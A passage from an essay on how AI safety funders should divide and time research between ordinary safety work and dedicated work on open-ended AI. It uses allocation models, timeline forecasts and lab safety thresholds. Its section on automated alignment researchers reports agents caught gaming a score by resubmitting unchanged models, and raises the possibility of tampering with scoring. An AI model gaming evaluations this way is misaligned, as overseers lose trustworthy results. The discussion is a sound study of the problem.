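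A small share of the budget can be wasted if a programme needs a minimum size to be useful. At $q=6\%$ the same formula gives 16 researcher-years out of 1,000. Suppose that a dedicated programme achieves nothing until it reaches 30 researcher-years and then follows the usual curve. Sixteen researcher-years would then be wasted. A programme of 30 would add $0.06\ln 1.6\approx0.028$ to the benefit and reduce the benefit from ordinary work by about 0.027, so it would only just be worth funding. If the minimum were 40, the gain would be about 0.035 and the loss 0.037, so the funder should spend nothing on the programme.

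Whether dedicated work has such a minimum depends on the project. Small teams have already measured how agents' safety changes when the agents rewrite their own notes and tools. Developing a working method for steering an open-ended search might require a much larger team to produce any results.

### Two kinds of carry-over

Much ordinary safety work would probably help on the hybrid route, but less of it would help on the from-scratch route. The model can include this difference in at least two ways, which can lead to opposite decisions.

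One possibility is that ordinary work does the same job as dedicated work, only less efficiently. Suppose each researcher-year of ordinary work is worth a fraction $t$ of a dedicated one on the open-ended route. That route then benefits from $D+t(N-D)$ researcher-years in total, and the best split satisfies

$$\frac{q(1-t)}{D+t(N-D)}=\frac{1-q}{N-D},$$

which gives a dedicated share of

$$\frac{D}{N}=\frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

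or zero if $t$ exceeds $q$. With $q=25\%$ and $t=10\%$, the share is 16.7%. It falls to zero surprisingly quickly because ordinary research is so large. If $t$ is 25%, a hundred researcher-years of ordinary work already supply the equivalent of 25 dedicated ones, and the funder has nothing left to add.

Alternatively, ordinary work may solve some of the problems completely and leave others untouched. Let $s$ be the fraction of the open-ended route's problems that it shares with the gradient-only route, measured by the harm they could cause. Ordinary work covers the shared problems, and only dedicated work helps with the rest, so the benefit becomes

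$$B=q(1-s)\ln D+\bigl[1-q(1-s)\bigr]\ln(N-D).$$

This is the original formula with $q(1-s)$ in place of $q$, so the best dedicated share is $q(1-s)$. With $q=10\%$ and half the problems shared, that share is 5%. It is zero only if every problem is shared or the open-ended route is impossible.

The table gives the best dedicated share under each assumption. "Overlap" means $t$ in the third column and $s$ in the fourth. These are different quantities, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

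| $q$ | Overlap | Ordinary work substitutes | Some problems are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| 25% | 10% | 16.7% | 22.5% |
| 25% | 50% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 10% | 33.3% | 36% |
| 40% | 50% | 0% | 20% |

When the overlap is small and $q$ is large, the two assumptions nearly agree, and a better estimate of $q$ is worth having. When the overlap is 50%, the choice of assumption matters much more than the exact probability. If ordinary work substitutes for dedicated work, dedicated work should get none of the budget at any value of $q$ in the table, whether $p$ is 10% or 40%. If some problems need their own work, dedicated work should always get some of the budget.

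This is close to a disagreement between Shah and Ecoffet and colleagues. Shah expected open-ended systems to pose the same safety problems in harder forms, while Ecoffet and colleagues thought the problems differed in kind. The substitution model fits a monitor that is built for ordinary agents but also catches some of an open-ended agent's misbehaviour. Choosing incentives for a search that has no written objective looks more like a separate problem, because research on correcting a written objective may never apply to it.

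Both are probably true of different problems. If a fraction $s$ is fully shared and ordinary work also substitutes at rate $t$ on the rest, the share is

$$\frac{q(1-s)-t}{1-t},$$

again with a minimum of zero. Take $q=25\%$, $s=50\%$ and $t=5\%$. The result is 7.9%, about a third of what the simple rule gave. For the same $q$ and $s$, it reaches zero once $t$ is 12.5%. A funder who believes in distinctive problems should therefore also ask whether ordinary research makes even slight progress on them, since a slight effect multiplied by a very large field can be enough.

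Dedicated work may also help ordinary systems. A monitor built for agents that change themselves could be useful on any agent that keeps notes. If each dedicated researcher-year is worth a fraction $u$ of an ordinary one on the gradient-only route, and nothing carries over in the other direction, the best share rises from $q$ to $q/(1-u)$. With $q=10\%$ and $u=20\%$, that is 12.5%. This is a reason to choose dedicated projects that are also useful on current agents, as long as they don't become ordinary agent research.

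### The next hundred researcher-years

The shares so far are for a field with no past research, but AI safety has past research, and nearly all of it has gone to systems without open-ended search.

Suppose researchers have done 900 researcher-years of ordinary work and 10 of dedicated work. The next hundred will bring the total to 1,010. If $q$ is 10% and there is no carry-over, the best total for dedicated work is 101, so 91 of the next hundred researcher-years should be dedicated. If half the problems are shared, the best total is about 50, and about 40 of the next hundred should be dedicated. If ordinary work substitutes for dedicated work at a rate of 10%, none of the next hundred should be dedicated.

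These answers differ widely, though all of them start from the same 10%. The larger ones also assume that old work keeps its value, that dedicated projects can absorb dozens of people at once, and that nobody else will fund them. Some of the safety work from before language models was of little use on later systems, so counting all of it exaggerates the backlog on the ordinary side. Ignoring ordinary research that companies will fund anyway is the opposite error, because the more of it they do, the less a charity adds by funding it too.

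Cotton-Barratt suggests that individuals and small groups should consider where extra resources would help most, while a whole society should often consider the best total allocation. A small funder can therefore reasonably give half its money to dedicated work while believing that the field as a whole should give 5%, provided that not every funder does the same.

### Clune's 1% to 5%

Clune comes closest to stating a rule for how much to invest when he says that even a 1% to 5% chance justifies "corresponding resources". If "corresponding" means proportional, this is the logarithmic rule with $q=p$.

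The remark was about research to build AI-GAs, and it applied only if the benefits of reaching general AI faster outweighed the risks of doing it this way. Clune expected AI-GAs to come first, so the low figures were a concession to sceptics. Capability funding would also change the probability $p$, since its purpose is to speed the approach up, whereas a safety funder has to respond to $p$ without wanting to raise it.

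The same probabilities give a wide range of allocations for safety research. If open-ended AI is three times as harmful, a $p$ of 1% becomes a $q$ of 2.9%, and a $p$ of 5% becomes 13.6%. With the slower early returns used above ($k=50$ and a budget of 1,000), a $p$ of 1% justifies no researcher-years, whether the harm is equal or three times as great. A $p$ of 5% justifies 5 researcher-years if the harm is equal and 100 if it is three times as great.

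Clune also argued that both paths were worth pursuing even if one was certain to lose the race, because an AI-GA would teach people about the origins of intelligence and could produce many different kinds of mind to study. This argument doesn't carry over to safety. A safety method for a system that nobody builds might also teach researchers something, but it wouldn't prevent any harm, and preventing harm is the reason to fund it.

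### Why divided effort helps in science

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide itself between a promising method and a less promising one. In his example, chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building toy models. Every chemist agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so they all choose it and fail, because only the models would have worked.

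Kitcher also uses real cases. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable for him as an individual.

One of Kitcher's models gives each method a chance of success of $P(1-e^{-\lambda n})$ with $n$ workers. $P$ is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited staff, and $\lambda$ measures how quickly extra workers help. If $P_1$ is the larger of the two values of $P$, the best number of workers on that method is

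$$n=\frac{\lambda N+\ln P_1-\ln P_2}{2\lambda},$$

and the community should divide whenever $\ln P_1-\ln P_2<\lambda N$.

The safety problem has the same algebra, with $1-q$ and $q$ in place of $P_1$ and $P_2$, so we can also test another kind of returns. Suppose there are 100 researcher-years to divide and $q$ is 10%. If 20 researcher-years achieve about 63% of what is possible on a route ($\lambda=0.05$), then 28 of the 100 should go to open-ended AI. This share is far larger than $q$ because the other 72 achieve nearly all that ordinary work can. If reaching 63% takes 50 researcher-years ($\lambda=0.02$), none should go to open-ended AI. People who think safety problems are close to solved should therefore be more willing to put research into open-ended AI than people who think ordinary research has barely begun.

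Kitcher's conclusion doesn't apply to AI safety as easily as his algebra does. His chemists all learn the structure once either method succeeds, but success in making one route to general AI safe helps on another route only if the results carry over. A perfect safety method for gradient-trained systems could leave an open-ended system as dangerous as before, and a perfect method for open-ended systems would be wasted if developers never built them. Du Toit's work would have been valuable whenever other geologists accepted it, because the continents had moved, whereas safety work dedicated to one route may never be valuable, depending on what developers decide to build.

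This means a safety funder has to discount for both the chance that the research fails and the chance that nobody needs it. Dividing the effort also protects less against failure than it does in Kitcher's community, where the minority may still succeed if the majority is wrong about the method. Safety researchers on one route can't do much to help if their colleagues on another fail.

To show how a community might come to divide its work between two methods, Kitcher imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize, with everyone on the successful method equally likely to win it. Some will move to the less popular method because it has fewer competitors. If extra workers help quickly enough, the numbers settle close to $P_1:P_2$, the same proportional split that is best when returns are logarithmic. But if a method needs a critical mass, a large community can get stuck on the other one,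 because nobody gains by being the first to leave. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who switches and takes the whole team along. For dedicated safety work with a high minimum size, a grant to an existing group would be a better way to reach that size than a series of individual fellowships.

In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg describes how he and Ryan Muldoon later criticised the model and developed an alternative, in which research approaches are points on a landscape that scientists don't know until they explore it. The alternative fits dedicated work on open-ended AI better, because nobody knows $\lambda$ or $k$ and researchers will learn them only by doing that work.

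### Funding without a target

Clune, drawing on Stanley and Lehman, argues that fixed targets mislead an ambitious search. This also suggests a case for diverse research that doesn't depend on probabilities. Rewarding people for lower carbon emissions a few hundred years ago would not have led to nuclear power, which Clune traces to a physicist's thoughts about trains and beams of light. If research works like this, a funder who supports only projects that visibly lead towards the goal will miss the ones that matter most.

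This is a good reason not to set the whole budget by formula. Some safety research on open-ended systems may matter for gradient-trained ones in ways that no estimate of $u$ would have captured. But the argument supports unusual safety research of every kind, not just research on open-ended systems. It also assumes that there is time to wait for useful accidents. Einstein's work led to nuclear power only after several decades, and safety research that arrives decades after general AI would be too late. The argument is therefore more useful for justifying a small fund for odd ideas, including some about open-ended AI, than for deciding the size of a dedicated programme.

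### Invented probabilities

The obvious objection to all these calculations is that their inputs are made up. No one has measured $p$, let alone $h$, $t$ or $s$, and a share of 16.7% looks far more exact than it can be. 80,000 Hours calls the absolute figures from its own scoring "extremely approximate" and prefers to use them for comparisons.

Kitcher faced the same objection. He replied that scientists already make rough judgements, such as that too many people are using one method or that another needs a critical mass, and that numbers are an idealised form of those judgements. His reply is fair, but it doesn't make the numbers more accurate. A funder who spends nothing on dedicated work has also made a judgement about $q$ or carry-over, even if it is unspoken.

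A better answer is that, with logarithmic returns, moderate errors cost little. If a funder spends a share $y$ when the best share is $q$, the loss in benefit is

$$L=q\ln\frac{q}{y}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-y}.$$

Splitting the budget wrongly does the same damage as cutting the whole budget by a fraction $1-e^{-L}$. If the right share is 10%, being wrong by a factor of two is tolerable, because spending 5% wastes about 2% of the budget and spending 20% wastes about 4%. Being wrong by a factor of ten is expensive, because spending only 1% wastes about 13%.

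Uncertainty about the probability is also easy to handle in the model. The benefit is linear in $p$, so a funder who thinks 10% and 40% are equally likely can budget using the average, 25%, without first settling which is right.

This answer works for $p$ but not for the structure of the model. For $q=10\%$, the recommended share has ranged from zero to 28% depending on how returns diminish and how carry-over works, even before counting past work. Averaging won't help much when dedicated work is pointless under one assumption and badly neglected under another. Evidence on whether ordinary methods make any progress on the supposedly distinctive problems would be more useful to a funder than another forecast of which route comes first.

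### Who should do the work

The model leaves out differences between researchers. Someone who has spent ten years on artificial life may be far better at dedicated work than at anything else. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, a larger difference than most of those between the routes.

The best share for the whole field doesn't determine how each researcher should divide their time. If that share is 5%, it makes more sense for one researcher in twenty to do dedicated work full-time than for everyone to spend two and a half weeks a year on it. Cotton-Barratt uses an example from Harry Potter to explain who should specialise. Hermione is the best of three friends at research, potions and wand work, but she should do the research, because Harry is nearly as good at potions and nobody else can do research well. Similarly,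 a researcher who is excellent at both kinds of safety work should take the one that others would do badly.

If the field has already reached its best split, another researcher-year is equally valuable on either side, and personal fit should decide. If it hasn't, the imbalance can outweigh fit. Suppose the best dedicated share is 10% but only one researcher-year in a hundred is dedicated. With logarithmic returns, the next dedicated one is worth

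$$\frac{0.10/1}{0.90/99}=11$$

times as much as the next ordinary one. A researcher should then switch unless they would be more than eleven times as productive in ordinary work. Some specialists would be, and a funder gains nothing by persuading them to move.

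## Should the work start now or wait?

A funder who has settled on a share for dedicated work still has to decide when to use it. Fifty researcher-years could be five people working for ten years from today, or twenty-five people working for two years once open-ended systems look more likely. The early team would have to guess what those systems will be like, but the later team might run out of time.

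### Working half-blind

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that she chose the wrong part of AI, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done far in advance is worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

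Open-ended AI has already changed in this way. In 2019, a researcher could have specialised in the safety of small evolved networks, like those controlling POET's walkers. By 2025, the leading experiments used language models that rewrote the code around them.

Ord also sees reasons to start some kinds of work early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens, so it is worth finding out early whether dedicated work is needed. Testing the Darwin Gödel Machine's safety with and without branching would help answer that. If branching made no difference, a funder would have a reason to plan a smaller programme before hiring anyone.

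Training is also useful for longer if it comes early. Someone who learns to run and measure open-ended searches can probably use that skill whichever kind of search turns out to matter. Early recruitment can be even more valuable, and Ord thinks one hour of it could produce a hundred hours of work later. But he warns that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. I see another danger in this case, because the careers of people recruited to make open-ended AI safe would depend on open-ended AI mattering.

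Finally, some work has a long lead time because it has what Ord calls serial depth. Each stage has to wait for the one before, just as builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth.

In 2014, Ord concluded that the next decade should go mostly to general preparation, and later decades to research on specific risks. Experts surveyed around then gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and the leading AI researchers among them gave 2050. The decade of preparation ended in 2024 and many forecasts now put human-level AI much sooner, so the essay no longer supports putting off all specific research. It still supports choosing projects that would be useful even if the guesses behind them were wrong.

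### Why early arrivals deserve extra attention

Each person already working on AI safety matters more if AI comes soon, because only they can help. If it comes late, many others will have had time to work on safety too. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, uses this to argue for more specific research now than Ord's reasoning alone would suggest.

He compares a little extra work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years ($S$) with the same amount aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now ($L$). The ratio of their values is

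$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{n(S)}{n(L)}\times\frac{r(L)}{r(S)}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of each scenario, $n$ is how relevant today's work would be to it, and $r$ is the total work done on the problem by the time someone needs the answer. A few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios. Their median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable, even though that scenario is much less likely.

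Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work done today attracts more work later. This reverses the result, making work on the late scenario about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. Guesses for the last ratio in the formula ranged from 1.4 to 30, so the answer could depend on whose numbers are used.

The formula can also compare an early and a late arrival of open-ended AI. If an arrival in the next five years is a tenth as likely as a later one, but the later one will receive twenty times as much safety work, then an extra year of work on the early arrival is worth twice as much as one on the later arrival. This assumes that today's work is equally relevant to both, and that every extra year of work raises the chance of success a little, which is false for a problem that nobody can solve in time.

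### A four-year problem with five years to go

Suppose a safety problem needs four consecutive years of work, and an open-ended route will produce general AI in five years. The funder doesn't know the route will succeed and waits for a decisive sign.

The work takes four years, so researchers can wait for the sign and still finish just in time if it comes four years before open-ended AI arrives. If it comes only two years before, they will finish half the work, even with twice as many people.

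A small team that starts now can change the outcome if the sign appears late. Suppose the work takes four years, with three people needed for the first two years, to build test systems and find out which methods fail, and thirty needed for the last two. Three people start today, finish the first half in two years and spend a third year keeping their tools up to date. The sign then appears, two years before the route arrives, and thirty people take over and finish as it arrives.

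| Plan | Sign four years before | Sign two years before | The route never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the sign | Finished | Half finished | Nothing spent |
| Small team now, more people after the sign | Finished | Finished | 9 researcher-years spent |
| Commit to everything now | Finished | Finished | 66 researcher-years spent |

The small team's *option value* is what it is worth to be able to finish in the middle column. Let $p$ be the chance that the route is coming, $w$ the chance that the sign is late if it is, $V$ the value of finishing in time, and $C$ the cost of the thirty people. If half-finished work is worthless, the option value is

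$$O=p\,w\,(V-C).$$

With $p=10\%$, $w=50\%$, $V=500$ researcher-years of ordinary safety work and $C=60$, this comes to 22 researcher-years. The team uses 9, so the funder should hire it. Committing to everything now would use 66 researcher-years for an expected return of 50.

The team is worth having whenever $p\,w$ is above about 2%. A 10% chance of the route is enough if there is at least a 20% chance of a late sign. A late sign would be likely if Clune is right that an AI-GA might make a large jump that nobody expects. The case for the team weakens quickly if unfinished work is still useful. If half the work brought half the value, the option value would drop to about 10 researcher-years, and the team would barely be worth having.

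I'm least sure of the four-year figure. Ord was also least certain of serial depth, and the business examples he knew covered a couple of years at most. If this problem needed only two consecutive years, waiting would do no harm even with the late sign. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine takes two weeks, so a team could do roughly a hundred in a row in four years. A long lead time would therefore have to come from something other than running experiments, such as training people or developing the theory needed to know which experiments to run.

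A small team might also notice the sign sooner, because it would know what to look for. The formula leaves out this benefit, which could be worth as much as the head start.

### Automated alignment researchers

Waiting would be easier to defend if AI systems could soon do the safety work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

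For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then proposed a training method in a short paper. Once a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and shared the result with all five agents. The rules barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model or using any benchmark data.

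On each benchmark the score was the fraction of the safety gap that the method closed:

$$c=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{old score}}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. A method that failed to improve one benchmark would score zero, however well it did on the others.

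According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven and took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

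The comparison favours the agents because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and humans closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

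In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The search optimised for that same audit, so the 65% figure probably overstates the improvement.

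For problems like these, a funder could reasonably wait. But the agents need something to optimise, and Chen and colleagues say they have nothing to work towards when a new or rare failure has no benchmark. Nobody has a benchmark for whether an open-ended search is drifting towards danger. The agents also relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used variants of one known technique, and in a single test without the literature survey, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They would have little published safety research on open-ended systems to draw on.

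Someone who expects AI agents to do a lot of cheap research later has a reason to fund a little human work first. A few people could build the tests and record which approaches fail, and the agents could then take over. The small team in the worked example has roughly this job.

### Errors that nobody catches

Even with benchmarks, automated researchers might produce results that look convincing but are wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They assume the research agents aren't deliberately sabotaging anything. They worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding how much we can learn about a stronger model from a test on a weak one.

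Training on human approval makes this worse, because the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. The agents may also make kinds of mistake that people don't, and copies of one model will tend to share them. Shared mistakes make agreement between studies weaker evidence. If five studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If all five rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false and would make them all wrong if it were, the chance is at least 5%.

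Bowkis and colleagues note that science usually corrects bad judgements by trying again, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Open-ended search seems especially vulnerable to this risk because it has no written objective to check the result against.

Automated research also speeds up capability work, which shortens the warning. Let $L$ be the lead time of the safety problem and $W$ the time between the sign and arrival, both at today's pace. If automation makes safety work $a$ times as fast and capability work $b$ times as fast from the sign onwards, waiting is safe only if

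$$\frac{L}{a}\le\frac{W}{b},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{a}{b}\ge\frac{L}{W}.$$

For the four-year problem with a two-year warning, safety work would have to speed up twice as much as capability work. That seems possible for failures that an agent can measure after 30 minutes of training. Chen and colleagues worry that safety work would fall behind on harder failures. These may appear only when an agent works for days, so feedback on them would be slower than feedback on capability.

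### How much time is there?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has some of the shortest published timelines. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its whole staff of human software engineers. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

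Their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), moved the forecast dates slightly earlier again. It also clarified that the forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown would make the real dates later.

Their simplest method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's estimates are that the speed-up is now twofold, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. Getting there takes

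$$\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx4.2$$

doublings, or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028. If the speed-up today were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the same sum would give 44 months and spring 2030. The result is surprisingly insensitive to the starting point, but it depends completely on the trend continuing.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

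Part of the gap arises because the groups are forecasting different things. An Automated Coder only has to write software, while the panel's AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The panel also seems to underestimate short-term progress. Its median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed. Still, nobody has a strong record on longer-term forecasts, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds none of the expert forecasts it reviews especially reliable.

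Short timelines favour work on the dominant route to general AI. If general AI arrives around 2030, developers will probably build it with methods they already use at scale, and a dedicated project with a four-year lead time would barely finish in time. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending more on AGI safety now, but that doesn't mean the extra money should go to open-ended systems.

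If general AI arrives around 2050, an alternative has far longer to mature. Deep learning took much less time than that to go from winning image-recognition contests to being the main method in most of the field. The extra years make $p$ larger, but they also leave more time for a sign to appear. A funder might give even odds to short and long timelines, and put $p$ at 3% on the short and 25% on the long. The average is 14%, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the long timeline, where waiting does the least harm. Long timelines are therefore a better argument for training a few people and building tests than for starting a large programme.

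Automated research could make an open-ended route arrive sooner. If such a route needs another 15 years of research at the present pace, and in two years AI makes the research five times as fast, the remaining 13 years of work would take 2.6. The route would then arrive in under five years, and a funder who had counted on 15 years to watch for signs would have less than five. The real gain would probably be smaller, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. Gradient training would speed up too, so the open-ended route might still arrive second.

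### Signs for changing the investment

The clearest sign would be a developer training a frontier model with an architecture or learning algorithm found by open-ended search. The search would have to have had no fixed target, and a comparison using equal computing power would have to show that the discovery accounted for a substantial part of the improvement. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time meets neither condition.

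But this sign might come late. A company that has trained such a model already has the method working at full scale, and may not tell anyone for months. If it kept quiet for a year, a two-year warning would shrink to one. Less conclusive signs could come sooner, and researchers can already test for some of them.

| What someone observes | Dedicated work | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model owes much of its improvement to an open-ended search | Raise sharply | Late |
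| A laboratory stops listing target skills because its task generator does better without them | Raise, mainly for hybrids | Fairly late |
| A self-changing system improves over several rounds and the gains don't shrink | Raise if the search is open-ended | Unclear |
| Agents from an open-ended search fail safety tests more often than agents from a matched directed search | Raise | Testable now |
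| Ordinary safety methods work equally well on both kinds of agent | Lower | Testable now |
| Better language models remove the advantage of keeping weaker candidates | Lower | Testable now |

How much a sign should change $p$ depends on how much more likely the sign is if an open-ended route is coming than if it isn't. If $p$ starts at 10%, a sign that is twice as likely raises it to 18%, and one that is ten times as likely raises it to 53%. Seeing no sign should lower $p$. If there were an even chance of seeing a sign within three years when the route is coming, and no chance when it isn't, three years without one would lower $p$ from 10% to about 5%.

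I would want the funder to write down in advance how it will respond to each sign, including the size of the larger team and the date the small one closes or moves to other work. Researchers whose jobs depend on the next sign will find it hard to judge it fairly, and so will a company that would have to slow down because of it.

### The laboratories' thresholds

Leading laboratories already watch for AI that accelerates AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either that capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, so Anthropic defined the threshold more clearly in version 3.1. The two can differ a lot, because a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

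OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement as a risk category, partly because it could create "new challenges for human control of AI systems". OpenAI promises not to deploy models that pose severe risks of this kind until it has built sufficient safeguards. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never explains what would count as a "superhuman research-scientist". It also points out that the safety report for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also set levels for AI that accelerates or automates AI research.

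These thresholds apply whatever method produced the acceleration. That is sensible for a company deciding on safeguards, since progress can be dangerously fast whatever its cause. But the thresholds are a poor guide for dividing a research budget between open-ended AI and other routes, because a gradient-trained coding agent could cross every one of them without any open-ended search.

They could also miss the from-scratch route, because a search in a simulated world might suddenly succeed without first speeding up a company's research. A promise about deployment also wouldn't cover a search that was still running.

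Crossing a threshold would still matter for timing, because it would mean that capability research had sped up and that two years of warning at the old pace might shrink to one. A safety funder should then hire the small team sooner, or give up on problems with long lead times, even if $p$ hadn't changed.

The thresholds would be more informative if a company that reports an acceleration in its research also estimated how much of the gain came from searches without a fixed target. This would be a modest addition to Anthropic's policy, which already provides for risk reports with outside review. The company could let the reviewers check the comparison runs. Otherwise, outsiders would have to infer the share from whatever the company chose to publish.
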